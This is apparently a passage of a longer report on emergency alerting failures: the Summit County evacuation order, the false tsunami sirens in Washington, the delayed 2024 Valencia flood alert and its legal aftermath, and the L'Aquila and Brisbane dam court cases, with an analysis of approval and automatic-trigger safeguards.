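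FEMA can't catch a mistaken alert as it passes through the gateway, because its staff don't know what is happening locally or what the sender intended. It also didn't officially track mistakes. It told the inspector general that it rarely received requests for help with them, but authorities didn't have to report mistakes they corrected themselves. This makes it hard to judge how often people send false alerts, or whether the programs have become safer.

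### The evacuation order in Summit County

Some alerts are false only for people outside the area in danger. In January 2025, during the Los Angeles wildfires, an evacuation warning meant for one area went to phones across Los Angeles County. Summit County in Utah had a similar failure on 9 August 2026, as the Rocky Canyon Fire moved towards the town of Henefer. The sheriff's office sent an evacuation order at about 3:15 p.m., according to KSL, a Utah news outlet. People far outside the danger area soon reported receiving it.

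The county published its findings in November. KPCW's *Summit County says human mistakes, software issues contributed to misfired evacuation alert* describes three kinds of fault:

- **User error.** The sheriff's office accepts that its employee made mistakes, though its spokesperson, Skyler Talbot, says a counterintuitive program contributed to them.
- **The interface.** The program, Everbridge, showed parts of the message in a different order from the one on people's phones. Some people saw "EVACUATE NOW" with little or no context. The employee had also drawn a circle around the intended area, but the boundary somehow disappeared before the employee pressed send. The program still gave the number of recipients as 107.
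- **Phone masts.** Each mast has codes that determine which alerts it sends out. Some distant masts apparently had Summit County's codes, so they may have repeated the order in places as far away as Wyoming. The county is still investigating this.

These faults probably combined to spread the order. Without the boundary, it may have gone to the whole county, and wrongly coded masts could then have carried it further. Better training for the county's employees can't correct the codes on a mast in Wyoming. Fixing the program would have kept the order near Henefer only if the fix restored the boundary and the masts broadcast only within it.

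The 107 figure was misleading even if the program counted correctly. According to KPCW, it was the number of Everbridge subscribers in the area. Cell broadcast doesn't depend on subscriptions, so that number doesn't measure how many phones will receive an alert. An employee who sees "107" will understandably take it as confirmation that the alert is going to a small area.

The number also misled people after the order went out. KSL reported in August that the program indicated only 107 phones had received the order, while residents' reports suggested it had reached a much larger area. The sheriff's office couldn't tell who had received it, or whether a correction would reach the same people. The office initially found no apparent problem with the program, and several more alerts then went out normally. Testing whether a program sends alerts may not reveal that it misleads its user.

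The sheriff's office decided not to send a correction by cell broadcast, because people near the fire who did need to leave might have thought the evacuation was over. Instead, it contacted all 27 of Utah's emergency dispatch centres, officials in Wyoming and the media, and sent texts and emails to Summit County residents. An all-clear to everyone did not carry this risk in Hawaii, because nobody there was in danger.

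That makes the decision defensible, but a correction could have first repeated the order for the named parts of Henefer, then told everyone else that it didn't apply to them. Writing that during a fire is difficult, which is a good reason to prepare it beforehand. The fire grew to more than 16,000 acres (about 65 square kilometres) but caused no injuries or damage to homes.

### The sirens in Washington

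On the evening of 29 November 2026, a magnitude 7.4 earthquake struck off Alaska's Aleutian Islands. The National Tsunami Warning Center issued a warning for the nearby coast of Alaska. When the warning reached the alert centre of Washington's Emergency Management Division, staff activated sirens all along Washington's coast. OPB's *Washington Emergency Management takes blame for false tsunami siren* (2026) quotes the division's spokesperson, Karina Shagren, as saying that people with the best intentions "activated the sirens before fully understanding the warning".

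*The Night the Sirens Sent Us Up the Hill*, from a resident's newsletter called seagullsentinal, gives the most detailed times, with the earthquake at 7:07 p.m. and the first sirens at around 7:25. The sirens sounded on and off until about 7:50, and at 8:03 the state posted that there was no tsunami threat. If these times are right, people in Washington also waited about 38 minutes for the state to correct its mistake.

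The tsunami centre never warned Washington, although according to the newsletter it was at first still assessing the rest of the West Coast. Sen's *Tsunami sirens accidentally activated along Washington state coastline, prompting evacuations* reports that the centre later said there was no threat to other Pacific coasts of the United States and Canada. The centre's warning was therefore correct, and the people who acted on it made the mistake.

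Staff had plenty of time to read the warning. FOX 13 Seattle's *WA reviews tsunami siren procedures after false alarm from Alaska earthquake* cites state modelling of a much larger Alaskan earthquake, in which the first waves take 3.5 to 4 hours to reach Washington's outer coast. If staff had spent ten minutes checking which coasts the warning covered, people would still have had more than three hours to leave. Earthquake alerts must go out too quickly for a person to approve them, but requiring approval for this tsunami alert would have caused little delay.

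Staff may have rushed because they were prepared for a different disaster, a large earthquake on the Cascadia fault just off Washington's coast, which could send a tsunami ashore very quickly. In Focal News' *Washington Emergency Management Apologizes for False Tsunami Sirens* (2026), a mother in Hoquiam said that a siren means she has ten minutes to reach high ground, and that she got her children there in six. A single procedure for every tsunami will be either too slow for a Cascadia earthquake or needlessly hasty for an Alaskan one.

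Matt Lessnau, a council member in Ilwaco, said the mistake had put lives at risk. He had heard reports of gridlock and minor collisions as people drove uphill. The newsletter describes orderly traffic, but it is one driver's account and doesn't cover the whole coast.

Local officials couldn't help much because the state hadn't told them what it was doing. Grays Harbor County's deputy emergency director, Hannah Cleverly, said her office learned of the sirens when the public did. People there said they couldn't understand the spoken messages, and some residents complained that no phone alert had explained the sirens or told them when it was safe. According to the newsletter, Pacific County issued its explanation at 9:18, nearly two hours after the sirens began.

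The division admitted that night that it had made the decision "before we understood the complete picture". It later apologised and announced a review, which it had not completed by 1 December. In its account, the division explains the misunderstanding but does not say who made the decision or whether anyone else had to approve it.

### What people do after a false alarm

Lessnau worries that people won't trust the sirens when a real tsunami comes. Research on repeated false alarms, including studies of US tornado warnings, has had mixed results, and some controlled experiments found only a small effect on behaviour. Even a small effect could matter on Washington's coast, where well over 100,000 people live in areas a tsunami could flood. Suppose that 90% of 100,000 people would leave when they heard a siren, and a false alarm reduced that to 87%. Another 3,000 would then stay behind in the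 next tsunami.

These figures are invented, and the effect could also be the opposite. People on the Washington coast practised their route and found out what they had forgotten to pack. Cleverly said residents of her county had done exactly what officials had trained them to do. That is a good sign, but their behaviour that night can't show how they will respond to the next siren after learning that this one was false.

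People also decide whether to believe an alert based on what it says and what is happening around them. On 1 February 2005, an employee in Connecticut entered the wrong code for a planned test, and television and radio stations broadcast an order to evacuate the entire state. A later survey found that 11% of residents received the message while it was on air. Of those, 63% were only a little concerned or not concerned at all, and 1%, or about one in 1,000 of all residents, tried to leave the state. The most common response was to change the channel to see whether other stations confirmed the order.

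People in Connecticut gave sensible reasons for staying. The message named no threat and no area smaller than the whole state, and they could see nothing unusual outside. In Washington, by contrast, people knew what a tsunami siren meant and where to go. The Connecticut survey measured reactions to a single implausible message, so it can't show whether earlier false alarms had made people sceptical.

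Summit County's garbled order said "EVACUATE NOW" without giving a place or a reason. Someone near Henefer who saw it might have wasted time looking for confirmation, or ignored it. A badly written alert can therefore cause needless alarm in one place and a slow response in another.

### Which safeguards would have helped

A second approver, a preview and a prepared retraction would each have helped in some of these cases, but none would have prevented all three false alerts.

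| | Second approver | Preview before sending | Prepared retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawaii | Very probably prevents the alert | Prevents it only if the officer chose the wrong item by accident | Cuts the wait from 38 minutes to about five |
| Summit County | Helps only if they check the map just before sending | Reveals the missing boundary and the garbled message, but not the wrongly coded masts | Tells people elsewhere to stay while repeating the order for Henefer |
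| Washington | Prevents the alert if they check which coast the warning covers | Reveals the mistake if it shows the sirens beside the area under warning | Reaches people's phones as soon as staff realise their mistake |

A second approver is most useful when they have information the first person lacks. Hawaii's other officers had heard "exercise", so any of them could have refused to approve the alert. In Summit County, a colleague looking at the same screen would have seen the same reassuring 107. Shagren's account of Washington refers to several people, so a second person there may well have shared the first one's misunderstanding, and their agreement would then have been as weak a confirmation as the agreement among the faulty seismometers in Nevada.

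An approver could also delay a real warning. Hawaii's checklist allowed up to five minutes for the first steps, including the alert, so a colleague in the same room could have confirmed the alert in time. Waiting for a supervisor who was out of the building would have been much riskier. The agency therefore needs two authorised people in the room on every shift, with a third who can step in if one is absent.

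For a distant tsunami, software could do the most important check itself by comparing the sirens' location with the area in the official warning, and block any sirens outside that area. This rule would have kept Washington's sirens silent on 29 November. Staff would still need a way to override it, because a warning centre can also leave out a coast by mistake, but they would have to give a reason before telling people to evacuate to high ground.

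## Valencia in 2024: a flood alert that waited for authorisation

On 29 October 2024, officials in the Spanish province of Valencia discussed a flood alert for almost three hours while people were already dying. The storm, of a type Spaniards call a dana, dropped a year's worth of rain on parts of the region in a few hours, according to The Local's *Spain court rejects trial for ex-govt leader over deadly 2024 floods*. The alert reached phones at 20:11 through ES-Alert, Spain's cell broadcast system. ES-Alert sends text that people have written and approved, and AI played no part in this alert.

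Sources differ on how many people died. Nuria Ruiz Tobarra, the judge investigating the disaster in Catarroja, counts 234 dead in the province and is considering six more cases (Europa Press' *La jueza de la dana deniega la condición de víctima*). News reports also give 230 or 233, and La Marea's *La jueza de la dana* (February 2025) gave 224 dead and three missing. The difference depends partly on what counts as a flood death. The judge includes a woman who went about 30 hours without her oxygen machine and died two weeks after the flood, although a forensic report found no causal link (Europa Press' *La jueza de la dana mantiene la consideración de víctima*). She excludes a man who fell down his stairs in a power cut the morning after the flood.

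### The afternoon by the clock

Jorge Suárez, the region's deputy head of emergencies, gave the fullest account of the drafting in testimony to a parliamentary inquiry (Congreso de los Diputados, 2026). The other times below come from the judge's orders, a video of the emergency committee's meeting and the testimony of Eva Sanz, mayor of Benetússer, a town that lost 11 people. These times appear in Ara's *The DANA judge sees "overwhelming evidence" of negligence by Pradas*, Diari València's *Catarroja Judge Upholds Handwriting Test for Salomé Pradas in DANA Management Case* and RTVE's *La alcaldesa de Benetússer asegura que "si el Es-Alert hubiera llegado antes* (2026).

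| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | Benetússer receives the weather agency's red warning |
| About 12:00 | The regional emergency centre tells towns to keep people away from rivers and ravines |
| 13:00 | Cars are floating in the streets of Utiel, in the west of the province |
| 17:00 | The emergency committee meets |
| About 17:15 | Suárez proposes a mass message to phones in Utiel |
| 17:38 | Suárez proposes an alert about the Forata dam |
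| 17:45 | The committee decides to send an alert but has no agreed text |
| From 18:00 | The Poyo ravine and the dry riverbeds that feed it overflow |
| 18:38 | Staff email a draft to the emergency control room |
| After 19:00 | The committee learns about the Poyo |
| 19:31 | Water reaches Benetússer |
| 20:11 | The alert goes out |

The red warning was for rain, but it wasn't raining in Benetússer when the water arrived from higher ground, down the Poyo ravine. Sanz said her town was on alert for heavy rain, not floods, and that its emergency plan expected flooding from a different river, the Turia. Without rain outside, people had little reason to think their garages were dangerous.

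The Júcar river authority measures the flow in the ravines. It publishes the readings online and automatically emails water levels to the civil protection services, according to Ara's *A technician, regarding the DANA alert*. A technician told the judge that nobody in the emergency department had the job of watching the ravines, and that staff had received no order to open the monitoring site. The contents of the emails at the critical time are less clear. The judge asked the authority for its Poyo readings from 16:13 to 18:42 and an account of how it passed them on, Crónica Económica reports.

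The committee was watching the Magro river, where the river authority had warned that the Forata dam might fail. Suárez asked for the dam's emergency plan, which included simulations of a failure, and he remembered wave heights of 4 to 7 metres in some towns. The dam held. The simulations may have made the danger on the Magro more vivid than the danger on the Poyo, for which the committee had no such figures in front of it. Meanwhile, the emergency number took 2,438 calls between 17:00 and 18:00, and Ara reports that overworked technicians in the next room didn't pass on what they were hearing from the towns near the Poyo.

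### Who could authorise the alert

Valencian Law 13/2010, published in BOE (2010), the official gazette, gives the regional minister for civil protection "single command" of emergencies. In October 2024 that minister was Salomé Pradas, who headed justice and interior. Under the region's flood plan, level 2 means local services can't cope, and command passes to the regional government. By 20:00 level 2 had applied to the whole province for about an hour, according to HeadTopics' *Jueza dana niega investigación contra alcalde de Aldaia por órdenes de confinamiento*. Pradas then had to decide what safety instructions to give the public.

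The committee brought together the emergency services, the river authority and several levels of government, but Suárez said it did not make decisions collectively. Its members could advise Pradas but not outvote her. Ara's *The Valencian government acknowledges that it was the Minister of Emergencies* reports that the regional government gave the judge a slightly different account, in which Pradas directed the response within a steering committee made up of herself and the central government's delegate.

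Suárez told the inquiry that he and his colleagues were civil servants who understood the chain of command, and that they had instructions not to send the message until the plan's director authorised it. One of the two technicians who prepared the alert told the judge that Pradas had said that nothing would go out until she confirmed it.

Once they had permission, a technician took 2 minutes and 35 seconds to validate the alert, about 1.5% of the time between Suárez's first proposal and 20:11. A faster computer would therefore have saved very little time.

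Some officials also wanted to inform the mayors before the public, although a phone alert would have reached both at the same time. The emergency centre's notes record calls at about 18:34 inviting towns below the dam to an online meeting (Europa Press, *La jueza pide al CCE que remita las grabaciones de llamadas*), but Suárez said no mayor managed to connect. The judge is investigating the failed meeting (Marco, 2026, *La jueza de la dana investiga la reunión fallida*).

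### Stampedes, confinement and the wording

Suárez's first text for the Forata alert recommended that people go to high ground immediately and wait for further messages. José Miguel Basset, who then ran the provincial fire service, objected that it might alarm people and cause a stampede. The worry was reasonable, since thousands of people could have taken to the roads in their cars to reach high ground, as they later did in Washington when the sirens sounded. Telling people to go upstairs would have avoided most of that risk, but the next draft dropped any reference to height.

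The committee then paused its meeting for about 45 minutes, when the news about the dam was at its worst. Suárez said he kept the video link open in case they couldn't reconnect.

The next draft told people to stay at home, which led to an argument about whether the regional government could lawfully confine the population. Officials consulted the government's lawyers. José Manuel Cuenca, chief of staff to the regional president, Carlos Mazón, wrote to Pradas "Salo, de confinar nada", roughly "no confining anyone, Salo", according to Infobae. In another message he ruled out confining the whole province but said confining people by zone was a different matter. Cuenca says his comments weren't binding orders. Translating the text into Valencian took up more time.

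The judge has called the legal discussion absurd. That is harsh on officials who had been through the Covid lockdowns, when confining people was very contentious, but she is right that the discussion needn't have delayed the alert. A minister's legal power to forbid people to leave home matters if the police are going to enforce the order, but a minister doesn't need that power to tell people that a flood is coming and that they will be safer upstairs.

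| Text | Main instruction | Someone about to fetch a car from a garage | Someone on a ground floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suárez's note, about 17:38 | Go to high ground immediately | Might drive the car uphill | Would probably leave or go upstairs |
| Draft emailed at 18:38 | Stay at home because of heavy rain | Might stay out of the garage | Would stay in danger |
| Alert sent at 20:11 | Avoid travel | Gets no warning about garages | Gets no reason to go upstairs |

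The draft of 18:38 was better than the alert for some people and no better for others. In an order of 13 October 2026, the judge wrote that "stay in your homes" could have kept people in La Torre, a district of the city of Valencia, from going down to a garage or out into the street. She said she still didn't know why officials had changed it (Infobae, *La jueza de la dana asegura que Pradas y Argüeso podrían haber*, 2026). Four weeks later, she described confinement as the wrong measure for ground floors and garages (Marco, *La jueza de la dana dice que faltaron "alertas y comunicaciones precisas*, 2026). Both orders can be right, because staying at home protects people on a third floor but traps those at street level. In Aldaia, one of the flooded towns, four of the six people who died were in their own homes.

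Better wording was available in the room, on a page of notes that Suárez later gave to the court. In June 2026 Pradas acknowledged writing them. The word "confine" is crossed out, but the notes also say to stay at home, move away from riverbeds and go to upper floors. They list several districts, including Horta Sud, where Benetússer and Aldaia are. Diari València's *Salomé Pradas admits writing Es-Alert notes* reports her lawyers' argument that Suárez took the page at about 19:45 to prepare two alerts, and that Pradas must therefore have authorised both texts by then.

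If that is correct, Pradas didn't cause the last 26 minutes of delay. It doesn't explain the two and a half hours before that, or why the first message left out the advice about upper floors. A second alert told people to seek higher ground, but Sanz has no record of it reaching Benetússer.

### Would an earlier alert have saved lives?

In February 2025 the judge wrote that the deaths were avoidable, although the damage was not, and that the alert was "notably late" and wrong in its content. She also found that firefighters couldn't have prevented many deaths, because their vehicles couldn't get through streets full of water, mud and floating cars. Warnings were therefore the main way to save people.

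Mazón's lawyer has argued nearly the opposite. In a submission in early September 2026, he claimed that most of the 42 people whose deaths he reviewed would have died with or without the 20:11 message, because it didn't tell anyone to go upstairs. By that reasoning, any delay attributable to Mazón after 20:00 would have made no difference. The judge replied on 4 September that this argument clears Mazón only by incriminating Pradas, who had authorised the message, according to El Periódico's *La jueza de la dana cree que la "tesis exculpatoria" de Mazón*.

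The lawyer makes a good point about the wording, and the judge largely agrees. But it is an argument only against sending the same text slightly sooner, not against sending a better text an hour or two earlier. Most of the deaths came before 20:11, so for most victims the second comparison is the one that matters.

Pradas's defence is that she didn't have the information. Her lawyers say that the river authority failed to report what was happening on the Poyo and that nobody told the committee when firefighters watching the ravine withdrew. According to Particle News, a news aggregator, she also argued in one of her appeals that there was no protocol for using ES-Alert, that the storm was unforeseeable and that nothing she did caused the deaths. The judge answers that officials had plenty of information and either ignored it, didn't understand it or didn't act on it. She points to the red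 warning, the emergency calls and the firefighters, whom the regional government had sent out and could have asked.

Both sides have a point, although the judge's is stronger. She has written that an alert at 17:20, with Suárez's warning, would have been fully effective. But by Suárez's own account, he was thinking at the time of people stranded on roofs in Utiel, and his next proposal was for towns below the dam. Neither message would necessarily have gone to Benetússer. For that, officials had to realise that the Poyo was flooding and then widen the alert area. They learned of the flooding only after 19:00, when mayors began to phone and the first pictures arrived. Waiting for approval therefore explains only part of the delay in the towns along the Poyo. The rest came from the people in charge not looking at the ravine, which was also a failure, but not one that a different rule on who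 may send alerts would have fixed.

There is still very good evidence that an earlier, better alert would have saved many lives. Most of those who died in Benetússer were in garages, and staying out of a garage takes no strength, money or transport. Sanz told the judge that a message telling people to go upstairs and not to go down to garages would have saved lives. The judge's order on La Torre lists people who died in cars, on foot and in garages, but also a man with reduced mobility who died at home and would have needed someone to carry him.

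The delay also made it harder to reach people. Power cuts began in Benetússer at about 19:00. At 19:50 Sanz asked the town's press office to tell residents not to go out, but the lines had stopped working, so nobody could send the message (Europa Press' *La alcaldesa de Benetússer afirma a la jueza de la dana* (2026)). When ES-Alert sounded, the water in her street was a metre and a half deep.

### Who had a legal duty to act

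Nobody has been tried or convicted over the alert. As of early December 2026, the judge is investigating two people, Pradas and Emilio Argüeso, her deputy for emergencies. The suspected offences include negligent homicide by omission (causing a death by negligently failing to act). Spanish courts require the accused to have been a "guarantor", someone with a specific legal duty to prevent the harm, and even great influence doesn't make an official a guarantor without that duty.

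On 24 February 2026 the judge asked the region's high court to investigate Mazón, because only that court can investigate a member of the regional parliament. Five judges unanimously refused on 16 March, and Ara's *The Valencian High Court rejects indicting Mazón* explains why. The region's law gives command of an emergency to the minister, not the president. Responsibility passes to the government as a whole only if the president declares a catastrophic emergency, and Mazón never did. The court also found no solid evidence that he had taken part in the decision on the alert, and called the idea "mere conjecture", according to El Cronista. It said his long lunch that afternoon might matter politically or morally, but not necessarily in criminal law.

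This is a reasonable reading of a law that names one commander, which has obvious advantages in a crisis. But it also means, awkwardly, that a president who stays away from the decision has no legal duty, because the duty begins when the president declares a catastrophe.

Mazón resigned as president in November 2025. On 27 April, the high court confirmed its refusal to investigate him (Diari València's *TSJCV Confirms Non-Investigation of Former President for DANA and Upholds Immunity*). It let the main investigation continue, and a provincial court has since said that the refusal doesn't amount to a dismissal as far as he is concerned (Diari València's *Catarroja Judge Revokes Carlos Mazón's Summons as Witness*).

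On 10 September the judge rejected appeals by Pradas and Argüeso, as Diari La Veu del País Valencià's *DANA* (2026) reports, and on 14 September she extended the investigation by six months, to April 2027. In her October order on La Torre, she found "clear indications" that the two could have prevented the deaths there if they had done their jobs. She said Pradas had already acted late and wrongly by the time Pradas concluded that the decisions were hers. Argüeso had said he didn't need to attend the emergency committee, which the judge found hard to understand because the agency he ran had convened it.

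An investigating judge made these findings to decide whether a case should go forward. A trial court would need proof, for each death, of what Pradas or Argüeso could have done and whether it would have prevented that death. In November the judge declined to open speculative investigations into the mayors because they had not been guarantors (people with a legal duty to prevent harm) in this emergency. The trials of scientists and engineers over an Italian earthquake and an Australian flood depended on similar questions about causation and duty.

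### What an automatic alert would have done

A year later, on 28 September 2025, Valencia's government sent an ES-Alert at 15:28, shortly after the weather agency issued a red warning and before the storm arrived. The judge asked for a report to compare the 2025 alert with the one in 2024, according to Ara's *The DANA judge wants to compare the last ES-Alert shipment* (2025). The 2025 alert shows that officials could use the system early when they wanted to, but not that officials in 2024 should have known to do so, because the 2025 officials had a catastrophe to learn from.

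If the region had agreed beforehand that a red warning would automatically trigger an alert, as a forecast triggers the release of aid money, Benetússer would have received it at about 10:00, nine and a half hours before the water arrived. But a red warning covers a large area and doesn't identify which ravine will flood. Nobody can wait upstairs all day because of one, so the alert should have been limited to easy precautions, such as moving the car early, postponing journeys and staying away from ravines even where it is dry.

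A second trigger, based on the flow in the Poyo, could have sent an alert telling people to take stronger precautions. If it had fired at 18:00, when the ravine was overflowing, people in Benetússer would have had about 90 minutes' warning. In Alfafar, where the mayor says water reached the streets nearest the ravine between 18:30 and 19:00, they would have had 30 to 60 minutes. Towns further upstream would have needed a trigger based on rainfall or on a gauge higher up the ravine.

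Apart from any gain in speed, the flow trigger also covers every gauged river at once. The committee's discussion was about the Forata dam, whereas software can compare every gauge with its threshold every few minutes, even when another river looks worse. The river authority's automatic emails already provided some of this monitoring, but they did not trigger any action automatically. The gauge would have to survive the flood and keep transmitting, which the gauges on the Bhote Kosi failed to do.

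A more modest change would have been to give Pradas a veto, with the alert going out ten minutes after staff emailed their draft to the control room unless she stopped it. Staff sent the draft at 18:38, so without a veto the alert would have gone out at 18:48, 83 minutes earlier than it did and 43 minutes before the water reached Benetússer. Pradas might well have stopped it, given the argument about confinement. But she would have had to decide by 18:48 and be able to explain her decision afterwards, whereas under the actual rule the alert didn't go out while people were still talking.

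But an automatic system would also have sent the draft as written. It gave heavy rain as the reason for the alert in places where none was falling, and told people on ground floors to stay at home. The wording of an automatic alert therefore has to be settled before an emergency, with the lawyers and the Valencian translators present. For the Poyo, it needed to say something like: "Flood coming down the Poyo ravine, even if it is not raining. Do not go down to garages or move your car. Go to an upper floor now and help neighbours who cannot climb stairs."

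## Scientists and dam engineers in court: L'Aquila and Brisbane

Nobody has stood trial over the Valencia alert, but courts in Italy and Australia have judged people who acted on uncertain forecasts. Italian prosecutors charged six scientists and an official with manslaughter over their conduct before the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila. In Australia, thousands of flood victims sued over how four engineers operated a dam above Brisbane in January 2011. The defendants lost both trials, but appeal judges later cleared the six scientists and the dam's owner. Neither case involved AI. The Italian experts relied on their own judgement, and the Australian engineers used a simulation model.

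### Six days before the earthquake

Small earthquakes had shaken L'Aquila for months when the Major Risks Commission, an expert panel advising Italy's Civil Protection department, met on 31 March 2009 to discuss them. Its main conclusion was that a major earthquake was unlikely but possible, according to Eos, a magazine for earth scientists. Bernardo De Bernardinis, the department's deputy head, had recorded an interview before the meeting. According to DW's *Italian court clears experts in quake trial*, he reassured residents that there was "no danger" because the small shocks were relieving seismic pressure.

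Most experts say he was wrong, and arithmetic supports them. It takes nearly 3,000 shocks of magnitude 4 to release as much energy as one of magnitude 6.3. An earthquake of that size struck at 3:32 a.m. on 6 April and killed more than 300 people.

The prosecutors argued that De Bernardinis's statements had persuaded people to sleep indoors on the night of the earthquake, and that more people died in collapsed buildings as a result, according to Live Science's *L'Aquila Earthquake Scientists Win Manslaughter Appeal*. They didn't accuse anyone of failing to predict the earthquake.

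In October 2012 Judge Marco Billi sentenced all seven defendants to six years in prison, two more than the prosecutors had requested. Science Chronicle (2016) recounts that he too stressed that they were not charged with failing to predict the earthquake. He faulted them for a "complete failure to properly analyse" the threat from the tremors, and for ignoring a 1995 paper that said a major earthquake was certain to strike L'Aquila by 2015. Physics World reports that, in his 943 pages of reasons, he also accused them of taking part uncritically in a "media operation" ordered by Guido Bertolaso, who ran the department.

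Many scientists objected that the convictions rested on a misunderstanding of how to calculate the probability of an earthquake. They were right about the 1995 paper. Even if its forecast had been completely reliable, the earthquake could have come in any of the roughly 300 weeks left until 2015, so the chance of it coming in the week after the meeting would have been about 0.3%. "Unlikely but possible" describes that quite well. But the impossibility of predicting an earthquake wasn't a complete defence, because a panel can still assess the risk badly.

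A 0.3% chance is far too low to justify emptying a city, but under the cost-loss rule it might be high enough for a family in an old stone house to spend a night in the car after a strong shock. People who hear that an earthquake is unlikely but possible can make that choice for themselves. If an official tells them there is no danger, they have little reason to consider it.

### Why only one conviction stood

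In November 2014 three appeal judges acquitted the six scientists and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to a suspended two-year term. Cartlidge (2015) reports in *Italy's supreme court clears L'Aquila earthquake scientists for good* that Italy's highest court, the Court of Cassation, upheld both decisions a year later. *Verdict of the Supreme Court*, a statement by Italy's national geophysics institute (INGV), reports that the court confirmed the six had committed no crime.

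The appeal judges blamed De Bernardinis partly because of the interview, according to Eos. He recorded it before the panel met, so he can't have been passing on its conclusion. The panel left open the possibility of a major earthquake, whereas he had told people not to worry about one. In effect, the judges held him, and not the scientists, responsible for his public statement.

The judges also seem to have considered causation separately for each victim. They acquitted De Bernardinis over 16 deaths but not over 13 others, according to Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk*, written before the judges published their reasons. The most likely explanation is that relatives could show for only some victims that his words had kept them indoors. The Independent's *Italian scientists win appeal against manslaughter charge* mentions about 30 plaintiffs,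 some of whom said they could prove that the reassurances had changed their habits.

Prosecutor Romolo Como complained that the acquittals put all the blame on De Bernardinis and his department. The acquittals do seem to imply that experts commit no crime if they stay silent while an official misstates the danger, which is uncomfortable when they are the people best able to correct him. But convicting them over an interview recorded before the panel met would have made it very risky to serve on one.

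### The dam above Brisbane

Wivenhoe Dam stores drinking water up to a level of 67 metres and keeps the space above that free for floods. Engineers hold back water at the height of a storm and release it over the following days. According to the New South Wales Court of Appeal's *Queensland Bulk Water Supply Authority t/as Seqwater v Rodriguez & Sons* (2021), about half of the Brisbane River's catchment lies below the dam, so the engineers can't control all the water that reaches the city. Above 75.7 metres, the first of three embankments is designed to wash away, causing an uncontrolled release, and at 80 metres the dam itself could fail.

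Four engineers worked in shifts at the flood centre. Their model, a set of hydrological programs, used real-time rain and river readings to compute how much water would flow into the dam. It could also include forecast rain. Under an operating manual that flood engineers had drafted themselves, the engineers' first priority depended on the highest level they expected the dam to reach.

| Predicted peak level | First priority | Main limit |
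|---|---|---|
| Up to 68.5 m | Keep rural bridges below the dam open | Release no more than 1,900 m³/s |
| 68.5 to 74 m | Keep urban areas from flooding | Keep the river below 4,000 m³/s at Moggill, just above the city |
| Above 74 m | Save the dam | Limit the damage downstream as far as possible |

The manual required the engineers to base these predictions on the best rainfall forecasts available. The Bureau of Meteorology supplied one-day forecasts for the area above the dam, and four-day and eight-day forecasts that combined several countries' weather models.

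The engineers first opened the gates at 4 p.m. on 7 January. For the next two days they kept releases to about 1,400 m³/s or less to keep two important bridges open. The table uses the court's figures, with the four-day rain forecasts as the flood victims' expert read them.

| January 2011 | Dam level | Inflow | Release | Four-day rain forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7th, 11:00 | 67.8 m | 2,225 m³/s | 50 m³/s | 50–150 mm |
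| 8th, 11:00 | 68.6 m | 1,399 m³/s | 1,085 m³/s | 100–300 mm |
| 9th, 11:00 | 68.5 m | 1,646 m³/s | 1,332 m³/s | 75–300 mm |
| 10th, 11:00 | 72.0 m | 8,059 m³/s | 2,044 m³/s | 75–225 mm |
| 11th, 10:00 | 74.1 m | 9,606 m³/s | 3,533 m³/s | 40–120 mm |
| 11th, 19:00 | 75.0 m | 6,876 m³/s | 7,464 m³/s | Not given |

On the morning of 9 January one of the engineers, Terry Malone, wrote in an email that 500 to 1,000 million cubic metres of water might flow into the dam over three days. The four engineers conferred that afternoon and decided to keep releases at the same rate. Two days later they had to release far more to save the dam, while the rivers below it were in flood. At the peak, releases made up between 39% and 51% of the flow at Moggill, according to the Supreme Court of New South Wales' *Judgment Summary* (2019).

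### Fallen rain or forecast rain

The flood victims argued that the engineers had based releases on rain that had already fallen and had effectively ignored the forecasts. Seqwater, the public body that owns the dam, replied that the engineers only had to consider forecasts in a general way and didn't have to calculate releases from them.

If engineers wait for rain to fall before releasing water, they lose time to make space in the dam. But if they release water early and the rain falls downstream of the dam, the release adds to the flood. A four-day forecast is a poor guide to where the rain will fall, and the bureau's forecasts used a grid with points 50 km apart.

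The forecasts were also too low. On 7 January, the four-day forecast was for 50–150 mm of rain. The court's daily figures add up to between 273 and 394 mm on the three catchments above the dam from 7 to 10 January. Even an engineer who had planned for the top of the forecast range would have expected too little rain.

The trial judge, Robert Beech-Jones, and the appeal judges agreed that the manual required the engineers to take forecast rain into account, but they disagreed about how to predict the dam's peak level. Beech-Jones thought the engineers had to assume that they would release no water. The appeal judges held that the engineers could allow for the water they were going to release.

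The same rain forecast led to different priorities depending on whether releases from the dam were assumed. At the time the dam held about 171 million cubic metres above its normal full level. Without releases, Malone's upper estimate of another 1,000 million would have taken the level past 75.5 metres, where the first priority was to save the dam. Releases of 1,300 m³/s over three days would have removed about 337 million cubic metres and kept the level below 74 metres, where the priority was to protect the city.

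### The same decisions under two standards

A sporting goods shop, Rodriguez & Sons, led the case for more than 6,000 flood victims against the water companies Seqwater and SunWater and the State of Queensland, which between them employed the four engineers. The victims sued in New South Wales, presumably because Queensland had no class action law at the time, according to the legal journal Hearsay.

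In November 2019 Beech-Jones found all three defendants liable in negligence. He judged the engineers by what a reasonably competent flood engineer would have done, and concluded that they had made "systemic failures" in applying the manual, not reasonable mistakes under pressure. The victims' expert had simulated other ways to run the dam, and the judge accepted three of them as what a competent engineer would have done. Under one of these, according to a model of the river, the shop would have stayed dry.

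SunWater and the state settled before the appeal. Neilson (2021), in *Seqwater decision to be reviewed for potential High Court appeal*, reports that they agreed to pay their share of almost A$900 million in compensation. Seqwater, which the trial judge had held responsible for half the damages, went ahead with its appeal and won in September 2021.

The New South Wales Court of Appeal applied a more lenient standard that Queensland law sets for public authorities. It described four degrees of fault:

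1. The person took the preferred course, even though someone might foresee harm.
2. The person made an error of judgement that others might have avoided, but didn't act unreasonably.
3. The person did something that a reasonable person taking precautions wouldn't have done.
4. The person acted so unreasonably that no authority in that position could properly consider the decision reasonable.

Ordinary negligence starts at the third degree, but a public authority is liable only at the fourth. Beech-Jones had held that this higher threshold didn't apply to Seqwater.

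Most of his findings against Seqwater's engineers for 6 to 9 January also depended on the assumption that no water would leave the dam, and the appeal judges held that the evidence didn't support those findings without it. They also rejected his criticism of the decision to end an earlier flood operation on 2 January, when the dam was only 10 cm above its normal full level and the manual worked in steps of 25 cm.

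This doesn't mean the engineers handled the flood well. Under cross-examination, Malone accepted that by 11 a.m. on 9 January the only reasonable decision was to release more water, and the appeal judges agreed. They excused him because Ayre, the senior engineer, was in charge and it was unrealistic to expect Malone to flood the bridges on his own authority hours before a meeting. Ayre worked for SunWater, so Seqwater wasn't liable for his mistakes.

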